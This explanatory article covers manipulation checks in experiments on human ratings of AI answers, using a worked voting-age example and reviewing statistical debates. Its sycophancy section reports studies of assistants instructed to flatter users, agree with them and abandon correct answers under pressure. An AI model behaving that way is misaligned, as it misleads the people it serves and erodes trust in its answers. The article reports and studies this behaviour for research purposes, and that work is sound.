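# Manipulation checks for stance strength in experiments on human ratings of AI answers

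## What a stance-strength check is and what it is meant to show

A manipulation check tests whether an experimental treatment had its intended effect. For instance, a psychologist who shows people a film to frighten them may then ask how frightened they feel. In some experiments on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers prepare chatbot answers that take a weak, moderate or strong position on contested political questions, and ask people to rate them for approval, quality or trust. These researchers can include a stance-strength check, or strength check for short, which is a question in which raters report how strong a position they thought the answer took.

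Researchers and raters can disagree about how strong an answer's stance is. Suppose that a researcher labels an answer "strong" and finds that people score it no lower than a balanced one. If the raters saw only a mild preference in the answer, the experiment did not test a strong stance, and the scores do not show that people don't mind an AI system taking sides. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since an answer that its writer thinks moderate can strike other people as a tirade. Raters can even miss which side an answer is on. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found that one of their effects disappeared when they kept only the participants who had correctly identified their chatbot's position.

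Such errors matter beyond a single study because developers train AI systems on human ratings. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes a procedure in which annotators rank several answers to each prompt from best to worst, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that would score well. Researchers also use human ratings to judge finished systems. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people to find out which AI answers win approval on both sides of an issue.

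The advice to check goes back to 1953, when the psychologist Leon Festinger warned, in one of the first articles on the laboratory experiment as a method, that it is "rarely safe to assume" that a manipulation will succeed. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) quotes him and reviews 614 empirical articles that five psychology journals published in 2015 and early 2016. A third of the articles included a manipulation check, nearly always a verbal question.

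### Direction, strength and the running example

Stance direction is the side of an issue that an answer favours. Stance strength is how far the answer goes toward that side, from balanced to fully committed. Both must refer to a definite proposition. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines a stance as how an individual would answer a proposition.

A single number can record both the direction and the strength of a stance. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had people mark their own beliefs on a slider from 0 to 100 and subtracted 50. The sign of the result gave the direction of the belief and its size gave the strength. The same arithmetic works for the position of an answer, but the midpoint is ambiguous. Timoneda's abortion scale runs from 0 ("illegal in all cases") to 10 ("legal in all cases"), and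 Timoneda notes that auditors typically give a refusal the middle score, which is also the score for an even-handed answer. Raters may well think better of one than of the other, so a researcher who wants a "balanced" version has to decide whether to write a refusal or an even-handed answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to test answers to the question of whether a country should lower its voting age from 18 to 16. The researcher writes five answers of about 150 words each that lean the same way, each more strongly than the last. An ordered set like this is called a strength ladder. The answers begin as follows.

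| Level | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 (balanced) | There is a good case for lowering the voting age to 16 and an equally good case for keeping it at 18. |
| 1 | Both sides have a good case, with a slight edge to lowering the voting age to 16. |
| 2 | The country should lower its voting age to 16, although the objections have real weight. |
| 3 | The country should lower its voting age to 16, and the objections to doing so are weak. |
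| 4 (fully committed) | The country should lower its voting age to 16, and there is nothing to be said for keeping it at 18. |

A thousand people each read one randomly chosen answer and rate its quality from 1 to 7. The answer's intended level is the number from 0 to 4 that the researcher gave it, and its perceived strength is the strength that a rater reports seeing in it. Asking about approval instead of quality would probably have made little difference to the result. Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair, and several similar questions, and the replies correlated strongly. Their study also had a balanced version and a version from each side's perspective, which correspond roughly to the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale, with no levels in between.

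The levels differ in how much the answer concedes to the other side, while the policy stays the same. Arguing for votes at 14 would be more radical, but it would answer a different question.

### What strength is not

None of the five sentences contains "perhaps" or "certainly", because certainty of wording is separate from stance strength. For example, "The country should perhaps lower its voting age to 16, and there may be nothing to be said for keeping it at 18" is a hedged version of level 4, and "Undoubtedly, both sides have an equally good case" is a very certain version of level 0.

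Researchers have shown that they can vary the tone of an answer while keeping the rest the same. Wu and colleagues had a language model add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" to an answer in a neutral tone, without changing its content or level of detail. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the experimenters similarly swapped words like "might" and "possibly" for words like "definitely" and "obvious", then checked that the edits had not changed the length.

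The two properties are still easy to confuse. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that rates how assertive a statement is. The instructions define assertiveness as how "strongly and confidently" the statement presents its arguments, and they also assign the maximum score to an answer that "punts the question". If the voting-age study used that measure, an answer that took no position would get the highest score.

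If the level 4 answer also sounds more certain than the others, the quality scores become hard to interpret. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that human annotators prefer more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness distorts their judgement of errors. Raters might therefore score level 4 higher because of its tone, and a researcher could mistake this for a preference for answers that take sides.

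Length raises the same difficulty. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from a French government website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and choose the better one. After allowing for formatting, an answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. They warn against calling this a mere bias, since a longer answer may also be more complete. Either way, length can confound a strength ladder. A balanced answer presents two cases and so tends to be longer, which means a researcher who does not control length will be comparing short committed answers with long balanced ones.

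Stance strength is also different from argument quality, though the two are easily confused because people call an argument "strong" when they find it convincing. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, explains that one large body of persuasion research defines a strong-argument message as one that sets off mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it. A level 4 answer can be fully committed but very badly argued, and a level 0 answer can present both cases well.

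A researcher can keep tone and length fairly constant across the ladder, but not the arguments. Adding "undoubtedly" to a finished answer leaves the rest unchanged, whereas turning level 0 into level 4 requires removing or disparaging the case for keeping the voting age at 18. A rater who notices the missing arguments may see the answer as one-sided or simply as thin, so it is useful to check what raters saw.

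### Three kinds of check

Questionnaires often contain several questions called manipulation checks, and they test different things. *No Harm in Checking* (Kane and Barabas, 2019) sorts them into instructional, factual and subjective checks. In experiments on stance strength, these correspond to the attention check, the factual check and the strength check.

An attention check tests whether the rater is reading, whatever the answer's stance. In the voting-age study it could be an extra line among the rating questions: "Please choose 2 on this line." A better-known version looks like a question about which sports a person plays, but a long paragraph above the options includes an instruction to ignore them and click somewhere else. Hauser and colleagues report that in the study that introduced this version, more than 30% of participants failed, and the experimental treatment affected only those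 who passed. A failure means the rater was not reading carefully at that moment. It gives no information about the five answers and little about the rater's attention ten minutes earlier. In another study that Hauser and colleagues cite, passing one such question correlated only moderately with passing another (between 0.38 and 0.46).

A factual check is a question about what the rater was shown, and it has a right answer. For the voting-age study it might read: "Which did the answer favour: lowering the voting age, keeping it at 18, or neither?" The right reply is "neither" for level 0 and "lowering" for levels 2 to 4. Level 1 is awkward because a reasonable person could call a slight edge "neither". A rater who gets this wrong has missed, misread or forgotten the content. Kane and Barabas point out that factual checks are useful when an experiment finds no effect. If few people could answer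 the factual question, the null result probably has more to do with inattention than with a fault in the theory.

Every rater could correctly identify which side the answer took even if the ladder of stance strengths had failed. A rater may know that the answer favoured votes at 16 but have found the endorsement rather mild. To measure how strong the stance seemed, the researcher needs the strength check: "How strong a position did the answer take, from 0 (no position) to 10 (fully committed to one side)?"

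Replies to this question can't be right or wrong in the way that replies to the factual check can. If people who read level 4 give it an average of 4 out of 10, the answer may be too mild, but the raters may also have skimmed it, or taken "strong" to mean "convincing" and given a low rating because the arguments were poor. O'Keefe uses message length to show how little a poor result on a perception question can prove about the text. If participants notice no difference between a long message and a short one, that is no reason to think the experimenter miscounted the words. Stance strength is harder to measure than word count. Anyone can verify on the page that level 4 concedes less than level 3, but there is no agreed unit for counting concessions, and the researcher's sense of the distance between two levels is one reader's impression.

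Some studies of AI use more than one kind of check. Wu and colleagues gave each participant 25 trials. In one trial, the AI told participants to select a particular response, as an attention check. After each AI answer, participants also had to indicate which side it had taken. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) asked participants how biased they thought the AI was, which is the same type of question as the strength check. It also asked them to pick the type of bias the experiment had mentioned from several options, a question with a right answer.

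The position of a strength check in the questionnaire may also affect responses. If the check comes before the quality score, it may change how people score the answer. Such a change in later responses is called reactivity. If the check comes afterwards, giving the score may influence how people answer the check. A researcher can avoid this choice by running a pretest, a separate study before the main one in which other people judge how strong a stance each answer takes.

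### Checking a group and checking a person

The thousand raters produce a thousand replies to the strength check, and the researcher can use them in two ways.

For the group as a whole, the researcher averages the replies for each answer and checks whether the averages rise with the intended level. They did in Yu and Rau's *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which showed people answers that sided with the user to five different degrees. Averages of 1.2, 3.0, 4.9, 6.7 and 8.3 for levels 0 to 4 would be a clear pass. Averages of 1.2, 3.0, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.0 would mean that raters could not tell the top three levels apart. The researcher could then learn nothing from equal quality scores at those levels about how people receive a strong position.

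Very different sets of ratings can have the same average. Level 3 could average 6.7 because nearly everyone answered 6 or 7, or because half the raters answered 10 and the other half answered 3 or 4. Tao and Bucy (2007), in *Conceptualizing media stimuli in experimental research*, criticize manipulation checks for reinforcing the assumption that people respond alike to the same material.

The other use of the check is to judge whether each rater saw the strength that the researcher intended. This requires a cut-off, which the scale doesn't supply. A rater who read the level 4 answer and replied 6 passes if the cut-off is 5 and fails if it is 7. The researcher also can't find out whether a rater would have put the five answers in the intended order, since each rater read only one.

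Researchers have nevertheless long used individual replies. In the 1950s Stanley Schachter studied whether anxious people prefer to wait in company. To make participants anxious, he had a stern experimenter in a white coat tell them to expect electric shocks. In some of his follow-up experiments the threat did not raise anxiety significantly overall. According to Hauser and colleagues, he then regrouped the participants by their own anxiety ratings, and the relationship he was looking for became significant, though it had not been significant between the randomly assigned groups. Because people had not been assigned to the new groups at random, the result was a correlation. The same regrouping in the voting-age study would put together the raters who rated the answer as strong, and they might differ from the rest in many ways, including their views on votes at 16.

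*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* separates two effects. The first is the effect of the manipulation itself, which in the example is the change in the quality score when people get the level 4 text instead of the level 0 text. The full-sample estimate of this effect compares everyone who drew level 4 with everyone who drew level 0, whether or not they passed a check. The second is the effect of the state that the manipulation was supposed to produce, here the perception that an answer is strong. Random assignment does not yield that effect directly, because the researcher can assign texts but not perceptions. A researcher might try to estimate it by dropping the raters who fail, ideally leaving only the always-passers, who would pass the check whichever version they read. But each rater reads only one version, and passing on that one does not guarantee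 passing on the other four.

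## The case for asking raters in the study itself

Suppose the voting-age study finds no effect, with all five answers averaging about 4.6 out of 7 for quality. This could mean that people don't care how strongly an AI answer takes a side, or that the raters never noticed that some answers were stronger than others. The table gives invented results for both possibilities.

| Level | Average quality score (1 to 7) | Average perceived strength (0 to 10) if raters noticed the ladder | Average perceived strength if they did not |
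|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 4.3 |

Flat quality scores across levels of stance strength are a finding about stance strength only if the raters noticed that the levels differed. Otherwise, the experiment never tested stance strength. Supporters of in-study checks argue that the scores can't show whether the raters noticed, so the researcher has to ask the people who gave them.

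Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, makes this argument for survey experiments in general. (ITT stands for "intention to treat", and the intention-to-treat effect is the full-sample estimate.) He lists seven reasons why an experiment can find no effect even though its hypothesis is correct. One is that participants were not paying attention. Another is that the treatment did not change what it was supposed to change, and his remedy is to ask participants about that directly. For example, in an experiment meant to make people think a military draft is more likely, the researcher should ask them how likely they think a draft is.

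Kane reports that estimates of the share of participants who are inattentive often fall between 15% and 40%. Suppose that attentive raters score level 4 one point below level 0, while 30% of raters skim and give both answers the same average score. The difference in the full sample is then 0.7 points. If the raters who skim also can't tell the answers apart in strength, a 7-point difference in perceived strength shrinks to 4.9 points, which gives the researcher some warning.

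Rereading the five answers would not reveal this problem, and an earlier study could miss it if its participants read more carefully than the thousand raters did. Because raters in the main study are randomly assigned to levels, a check there also lets the researcher compare those assigned level 4 with those assigned level 0 on both perceived strength and quality. Any difference in either is an effect of the text.

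A strength check is also useful when the scores differ. Suppose two teams each find the same 0.6-point drop in quality score from their balanced answer to their most committed one, but perceived strength rises by 7 points between the answers in one study and by only 1.5 in the other. The score then falls by about 0.09 points per point of perceived strength in the first study (0.6 ÷ 7) and by 0.4 in the second (0.6 ÷ 1.5). These figures assume that the text affects the score only through perceived strength, so they are misleading if the committed answer also seems ruder or less substantial than the balanced one.

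Even if the manipulation check clearly passes, some of Kane's other explanations remain possible. Supporters of votes at 16 might rate level 4 higher than level 0 while opponents rate it lower, leaving the average unchanged. The study may also be too small. Kane warns that a sample of 1,000 can look ample, but dividing it among five conditions and then into subgroups may leave only a few dozen people in each comparison. The voting-age study has 1,000 raters and five conditions.

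### Finding out why a check failed

If perceived strength doesn't rise with the intended level, factual checks can help the researcher find out why. Kane and Barabas examined how published experiments had used manipulation checks, then repeated several of those experiments with factual checks added. They advise placing factual checks just after the outcome question.

A factual check can show whether raters who read different answers took in different content. An ordinary attention check, such as "Please choose 2 on this line", can't show this because its right reply is the same for every rater. The right reply to "Which side did the answer favour?" depends on the answer the rater saw, so if raters assigned level 0 mostly reply "neither" and those assigned level 4 mostly reply "lowering the voting age", the two groups took in different content.

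The factual and strength checks are most informative together. If many raters can't name the side, inattention is the most likely reason for a flat strength check. If nearly all of them can name it but rate levels 2, 3 and 4 as equally strong, the ladder or the question is more likely at fault. Kane describes an extreme case of a weak treatment, in which only one sentence varies and it is buried in several paragraphs that stay the same. The voting-age answers would come close to this if the researcher changed the opening sentence but almost none of the other 130 words.

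Kane suggests checking whether the question is at fault by testing whether the replies correlate with characteristics that ought to predict them, such as education, age or political attitudes. If they correlate with none, the question may be measuring mostly noise. This test is harder to interpret for stance strength, because a correlation with raters' views on votes at 16 would show that the replies aren't random, but would also suggest that those views had influenced how they perceived the answers.

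Researchers in public administration have also used checks to choose between wordings. In the United States, for example, people are more likely to understand that the state runs a nursing home if the text calls it "government owned" rather than "public", a word that also describes companies with shareholders. A researcher could likewise use strength checks to revise two levels that raters can't tell apart. Other researchers have compared pass rates to see whether one recruitment website supplies more careful participants than another, or whether higher pay makes participants more attentive. Those comparisons need a factual check, since a strength check has no natural pass rate.

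Few researchers take the advice. Kane notes that well under half of published experiments in political science include a manipulation check.

### How often people misread an AI answer

The best evidence that misreading can change a result comes from Wu and colleagues, who recruited 320 American adults. They excluded six for failing an attention check and ten for getting fewer than half of the factual questions right, which left 304. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion, first alone and then after reading an AI answer. The answers varied in detail (low or high) and in how confident they sounded (low, medium or high). The AI always gave the correct answer on factual claims, while on opinions it supported the participant's initial view half the time and opposed it the other half.

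On the same page as their second belief rating, participants had to say which side the AI had taken ("true" or "false" for factual claims, "agree" or "disagree" for opinions). They chose the wrong side in 712 trials (9.8%).

Those errors changed how people appeared to respond to AI. A participant who leans slightly toward a statement might read an AI comment opposing it, mistake the comment for support, and become surer of her view. She would then count as moving against the AI if the trial were sorted by the side the AI actually took, but as following it if sorted by the side she thought it took. Wu and colleagues sorted every trial both ways.

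| What happened to the participant's belief | Judged by the AI's actual side | Judged by the side the participant reported |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Already on the AI's side and became surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Stayed on the other side but became less sure | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Did not change | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Moved against the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

People moved against the AI in almost a fifth of trials. Without the check, the researchers might have attributed this to distrust or stubbornness. Based on the check, people in over a third of those trials seem to have been following an answer they had misunderstood.

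However, the drop may be partly an artefact of the check. Some participants may have understood the AI's view, rejected it, and then reported their own new opinion as the AI's. They might have inferred the AI's side from their own final opinion, or taken "agree or disagree" as a question about themselves. The analysis would wrongly count them as having misread the AI and followed it.

The published figures allow a rough test of this. In 75% of the misread trials, or about 530 of the 712, participants moved against the AI's actual side and so toward the side they had reported. The fall from 19.3% to 12.2% implies that they moved away from the reported side in only about 20 trials and did not change in the rest. Participants who identified the AI's side correctly moved against it in 13% of trials. At that rate, about 90 of the misread trials should have gone against the reported side. Participants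 who misread the AI tended to be less certain at the start, so they may have been easier to persuade. Even so, their replies match their own movements suspiciously well. The true share of moves against the AI probably lies between 12.2% and 19.3%.

Raters misread answers about equally often whatever the answers' detail and confidence, so misreading probably weakened the effects Wu and colleagues were looking for without favouring one condition over another. In a study that varies stance strength in steps, misreading may be more common in some conditions than others, because a slight preference is easier to miss than a full endorsement.

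The check in Wu and colleagues' study covered only stance direction, so a participant who mistook a mild comment for a fierce one would have passed. If raters get the side wrong in nearly one reply in ten, they probably miss finer differences in strength at least as often, but the study did not measure this.

It also did not ask participants to rate how confident or detailed each answer seemed, so the properties that the researchers had varied went unchecked. On average, medium-confidence answers moved beliefs 15.6 points toward the AI's side and high-confidence answers moved them 13.2 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make an answer less persuasive. That explanation holds only if participants saw the high-confidence answers as more confident than the medium ones. Words such as "undoubtedly" make this plausible, but confirming it would have required ratings from the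 participants.

### Soft and hard sycophancy

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a study of sycophancy in AI systems, shows what a researcher loses by leaving the question out. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with and flatter users. The study used instructions to turn one language model into several assistants. The "objective" assistant had to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" assistant had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The "hard-sycophantic" assistant had to agree, back down when challenged and never call the user wrong. A baseline assistant received no extra instructions.

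In one of Naveed and Fain's two experiments, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the assistants, rating it on five-point scales after each discussion. The objective assistant did worst, averaging 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic assistant on respect, satisfaction or trust. Naveed and Fain conclude that making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic does not necessarily make people see it more positively.

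It isn't clear whether the participants saw it as more sycophantic. After each discussion they answered ten questions, none of which asked how agreeable or flattering the assistant had been. The two closest questions asked whether it had considered several perspectives fairly and whether it had encouraged the participant to consider other viewpoints, but Naveed and Fain do not report the replies for each assistant. They established the differences between the assistants with benchmarks, standard sets of prompts for testing a model's behaviour.

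| Benchmark result | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that validate the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Responses that accept the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Conflicts in which the assistant clears both sides of blame | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

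Participants may well have had much the same experience with the soft and hard sycophantic assistants, which validated users equally often. The largest gap between the two appeared when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. People discussing a four-day week with an assistant that already agrees with them have little reason to keep insisting, and the discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges. Each participant also used only one assistant, so nobody could compare assistants.

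What the similar ratings mean depends on whether raters noticed the additional flattery. If they noticed it and didn't rate it higher, developers have less reason to fear that training on human ratings will make their models more sycophantic than they already are. If they didn't notice it, the study doesn't show how they would rate flattery that was obvious to them. It would also suggest that ratings are a poor safeguard against flattery, since raters can't penalize it when they don't notice it.

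Even with a check, the study could easily have missed a small difference in ratings, because it had about 50 people per assistant and average ratings above 4 on a five-point scale left little room for improvement. Some questions also do not require a check. For example, a developer who only wants to know whether the hard-sycophantic instructions would raise satisfaction in short policy discussions can use the ratings without one.

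The low ratings for the objective assistant are hard to interpret for a different reason. Participants evidently noticed something about it, but its instructions also told it to be direct, keep answers short and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of manner. Asking participants how much the assistant had disagreed with them, and separately how warm it had been, would have helped show which of these differences they noticed.

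*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes three tests of whether its assistants behaved as intended: benchmarks before the study, a language model's assessment of a sample of the real conversations, and questions to the participants. The sampled conversations matter in a chat experiment because each participant sees different text, and an assistant that flatters on a benchmark may have little occasion to do so in a particular discussion. But a transcript can't show that the participant felt flattered, however flattering the assistant was.

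Yu and Rau used fixed answers and had the same people rate both sycophancy and trust. Three specialists in human-computer interaction had already reviewed the answers, but Yu and Rau still asked participants to rate six statements, including "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Two questionnaires, one about conflicts at work and one about personal conflicts, produced 1,003 valid responses. Perceived sycophancy rose through the levels as intended, while trust rose and then fell.

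If Yu and Rau had asked only about trust, the fall in trust could have meant that the most effusive answers seemed less sycophantic than those one level below. The sycophancy ratings make that explanation unlikely. They are weaker evidence that perceived sycophancy caused the fall, because several of the statements participants rated are criticisms. A participant who distrusted an answer for some other reason might also have agreed that the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear."

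## The case against relying on in-study checks

Critics make two independent arguments against in-study checks. The first is that a passed check shows that raters noticed the difference in stance strength, but not that this difference changed their scores. The second is that answering the check question may affect what a rater does next.

### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose the researcher in the voting-age study wrote the level 4 answer carelessly, so that it is longer, more certain in tone and less polite than the level 0 answer. Its average quality rating is 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for level 0, while average perceived strength rises from 1.2 to 8.2 out of 10. The manipulation clearly passes the strength check. But raters may have marked the answer down because it rambled, sounded arrogant or was rude. The answer did take a strong position, so they would have reported that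 in any of these cases.

If only stance strength could explain a drop in the quality score, the researcher doesn't need a check, and a failed one would not overturn the result. If other explanations exist, a passed check doesn't eliminate them. A failed check doesn't prove them either, since raters may have misunderstood the check question. The psychologists Sigall and Mills made this argument in 1998, and *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates it case by case.

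Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, gives the example of pilots who fly better in a simulator after a task designed to make them more alert. A journal editor rejects the study because it did not check alertness, and suggests that the task might have increased motivation instead. Trafimow replies that measuring alertness would not answer this objection, because the task could have increased both alertness and motivation. The better flying already shows that the task had an effect.

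A result helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If strength and rudeness seem equally likely to have caused the drop, and the check is about 95% likely to pass either way, the two causes remain equally likely after it passes. Sawyer, Lynch and Brinberg (1995) use this kind of reasoning in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Information Value of Manipulation and Confounding Checks* to work out when checks help to separate competing theories.

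Fayant and colleagues go further and call checks uninformative about whether an experiment tested the intended concept. That is too strong, because a passed check is evidence against the possibility that raters disliked a rude answer without noticing that it took a side. Raters were never likely to miss the stance at level 4, but they could plausibly miss it at level 1, which gives only "a slight edge" to lowering the voting age. A check is therefore more informative about small differences between levels than about the difference between the lowest and highest levels.

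The critics also object less to checks when an experiment finds no effect. Trafimow accepts that a check can be useful then, and advises researchers to omit it only when they are confident of both the hypothesis and the manipulation. Few researchers could be that confident about stance strength, so his advice favours a check in the voting-age study. Fayant and colleagues see less benefit even here, because the replies may reflect something that merely accompanies the intended property. For instance, raters might call an answer "strong" because it was rude.

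Many researchers expect more from a check than it can provide. In 2016 Fayant and colleagues asked 101 researchers at a social psychology conference to review a summary of an experiment. In the summary, students agreed more with a speaker who was fully committed to student activities than with a lightly committed one, supposedly because they found her more likeable, though they might also have been in a better mood or thought her more important. Half of the reviewers read that a check on likeability had succeeded, and the others read nothing about a check.

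Of the reviewers who read about an experiment without a check, 71% said that adding one would let researchers conclude that likeability had caused the effect, but only 40% of those who read about a successful check said that it allowed this conclusion. Perhaps the gap in the logic is easier to see once the check has been done. Across both groups, 78% considered a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Reviewers who read about the check were slightly more confident in the likeability explanation (5.1 out of 10, against 4.5), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

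### Linking perceived strength to the scores

The researcher has a perceived strength and a quality score for every rater, and can see whether raters who perceived a stronger stance gave lower scores. In 2014 Lench, Taylor and Bench proposed using replies to manipulation checks in this way, as a mediator, a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome.

The analysis first estimates how much the assigned answer raises perceived strength, here 7 points. It then estimates how much the quality score changes with each extra point of perceived strength among people who read the same answer. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the drop in quality score that supposedly came from perceived strength.

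Random assignment supports only the first estimate. Pirlott and MacKinnon (2016) point out in *Design approaches to experimental mediation* that researchers do not randomly assign participants to levels of the mediator. The second estimate is therefore a correlation, like the one Schachter found when he regrouped participants by their anxiety ratings.

Suppose that rudeness caused the entire 0.6-point drop. Suppose also that opponents of votes at 16 see both answers as 2 points stronger than supporters do, and score both 0.2 points lower because the idea annoys them. Among people who read the same answer, each extra point of perceived strength then goes with a score 0.1 points lower. The indirect effect is 7 × 0.1, or 0.7 points. The analysis would attribute the whole drop and a little more to perceived strength, even though perceived strength had no effect.

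The researcher could correct this error by asking raters for their views in advance and adjusting for them. Raters would still differ in other ways, such as how critical they are in general. A rater who has just given an answer a low score may also justify it by calling the answer extreme, in which case the causation runs the other way. Hauser and colleagues conclude that mediation analysis gives only correlational evidence unless a further experiment manipulates the mediator. When Trafimow tested mediation analysis on two absurd hypotheses about planets, it rejected the hypothesis that a planet's mass causes its velocity but strongly supported the hypothesis that its velocity causes its mass.

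Measurement error also biases the estimates. A rater who replies 7 today might reply 6 or 8 tomorrow. If half of the variation in replies among people who read the same answer is random error, the estimated change in score per point will be about half its true size. The indirect effect shrinks by the same proportion, and the analysis attributes the missing half to something other than perceived strength. So even if strength caused the drop, a noisy check could make rudeness look partly responsible. Hauser and colleagues add that measurement error can even reverse the sign of an estimate in an analysis with several variables.

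A very precise check doesn't solve the problem. If nearly everyone gives level 4 an 8 and level 0 a 1, the replies contain almost the same information as the assigned level. People who read the same answer then differ too little in their replies for the study to estimate how perceived strength relates to the score.

Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated this situation. Each simulated experiment had 100 participants, and the psychological state that the manipulation targeted was always related to the outcome. When the manipulation was perfect and the check almost free of error, the analysis found a significant indirect effect in all of the experiments in some settings, but in only 9% or 16% of them in others. Some of the significant effects had the wrong sign. These came from settings that would be rare in real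 data, where the check replies followed the state closely but were much less related to the outcome than the state was. The low detection rates are more worrying because they arose in more natural settings. The analysis gave more sensible results when the manipulation was weaker and left large differences between people in the same condition. It is therefore least dependable for a ladder whose levels raters can easily tell apart.

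Another approach, instrumental-variables analysis, uses only the differences that random assignment created. In its simplest form, it divides the drop in quality score by the rise in perceived strength, as in the earlier comparison of two teams' results. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends it as a complement to the full-sample estimate. But the method assumes that only perceived strength lowered the scores, so it can't help a researcher who suspects that rudeness did.

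A new experiment would be more convincing than any of these analyses. *Establishing a causal chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) argues that when a proposed process is easy to both manipulate and measure, a series of experiments is better than mediation analysis. In the voting-age study, the researcher could write polite and rude versions of the level 0 and level 4 answers. If the quality score drops as much between the two polite answers as it did before, rudeness was not the cause.

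### Asking about the other explanations

Supporters of checks can also reply to the logical argument by asking raters more questions. *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* (Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager, 2021) defends checks as a way to test an experiment's premises and encourage better design. The voting-age study depends on its levels differing in stance strength but not in other things that raters care about. The researcher can ask raters how polite, certain and accurate each answer seemed, then test whether these ratings differ between levels. Marketing researchers call these questions confounding checks. *Checking the Success of Manipulations in Marketing Experiments* (Perdue and Summers, 1986) reviewed 34 experiments and found that most researchers knew about manipulation checks but few looked systematically for confounds.

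Researchers can measure some properties of an answer, such as its word count, without asking participants. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), the experimenters used chat logs to compare the number and length of messages from supportive and contrarian AI teammates. They asked participants only about things they couldn't determine from the logs, such as how supportive each teammate had seemed.

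Suppose the researcher rewrites level 4 to match level 0 in length and politeness, and the quality score still drops by 0.6 points. Two hundred raters read each answer, and their replies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The results in the table are invented.

| Question (0 to 10) | Level 0 | Level 4 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong a position did the answer take? | 1.2 | 8.2 | 7.0 (6.5 to 7.5) |
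| How polite was it? | 7.1 | 7.0 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |
| How accurate was it? | 6.4 | 6.2 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) |
| How certain did it sound? | 5.0 | 6.9 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |

Politeness is now an unlikely explanation for the drop. Even if level 4 seemed 0.6 points less polite, each point of politeness would have to raise the quality rating by a full point to explain the drop. With only 25 raters per answer, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 1.3. The difference in politeness would still not be statistically significant, but it would be much harder to dismiss as an explanation, because if level 4 seemed 1.5 points less polite, each point would need to raise the quality rating by only 0.4 points. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how large a difference in politeness would matter and test whether the data rule it out, which is called an equivalence test.

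The politeness question must also be able to detect rudeness. If raters give every AI answer about 7 out of 10 for politeness, finding no difference between two answers is weak evidence that they are equally polite. Trafimow's remedy is to show that another manipulation does change the ratings. The researcher could include an AI answer that insults people who want to keep the voting age at 18, and check that raters score it as less polite.

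*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with 240 participants, shows why the width of the interval matters. The experimenters personalized the advice's style, its context, both or neither, and checked how each change affected perceptions of the other property. Personalizing the context raised the context rating by 2.18 points on a seven-point scale and left the style rating unchanged, with an interval of −0.40 to 0.40. Personalizing the style raised the style rating by only 0.51 points, while the context rating fell by 0.35. That fall was not statistically significant, but its interval ran from −0.74 to 0.03, so the unintended change may have been larger than the intended one.

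Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, separated the trait they wanted to change from the one they wanted to hold constant more clearly. They studied how people use advice from several AI systems at once, and wanted to make the advisers seem more human without making them seem more competent. They tested this on 61 people, about half of whom saw each version. On a scale from 0 to 6, the rating for having a personality was 1.39 for the machine-like advisers and 4.07 for the human-like ones, while perceived competence was nearly the same (4.16 and 4.13).

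In the main experiment, the human-like advisers seemed more useful in some tasks. The competence ratings make it less likely that this was because they seemed more competent. But the sample was small, and the published averages and standard deviations imply an interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.6 for the difference in competence. A modest difference remains possible, though it would be far smaller than the change in perceived personality.

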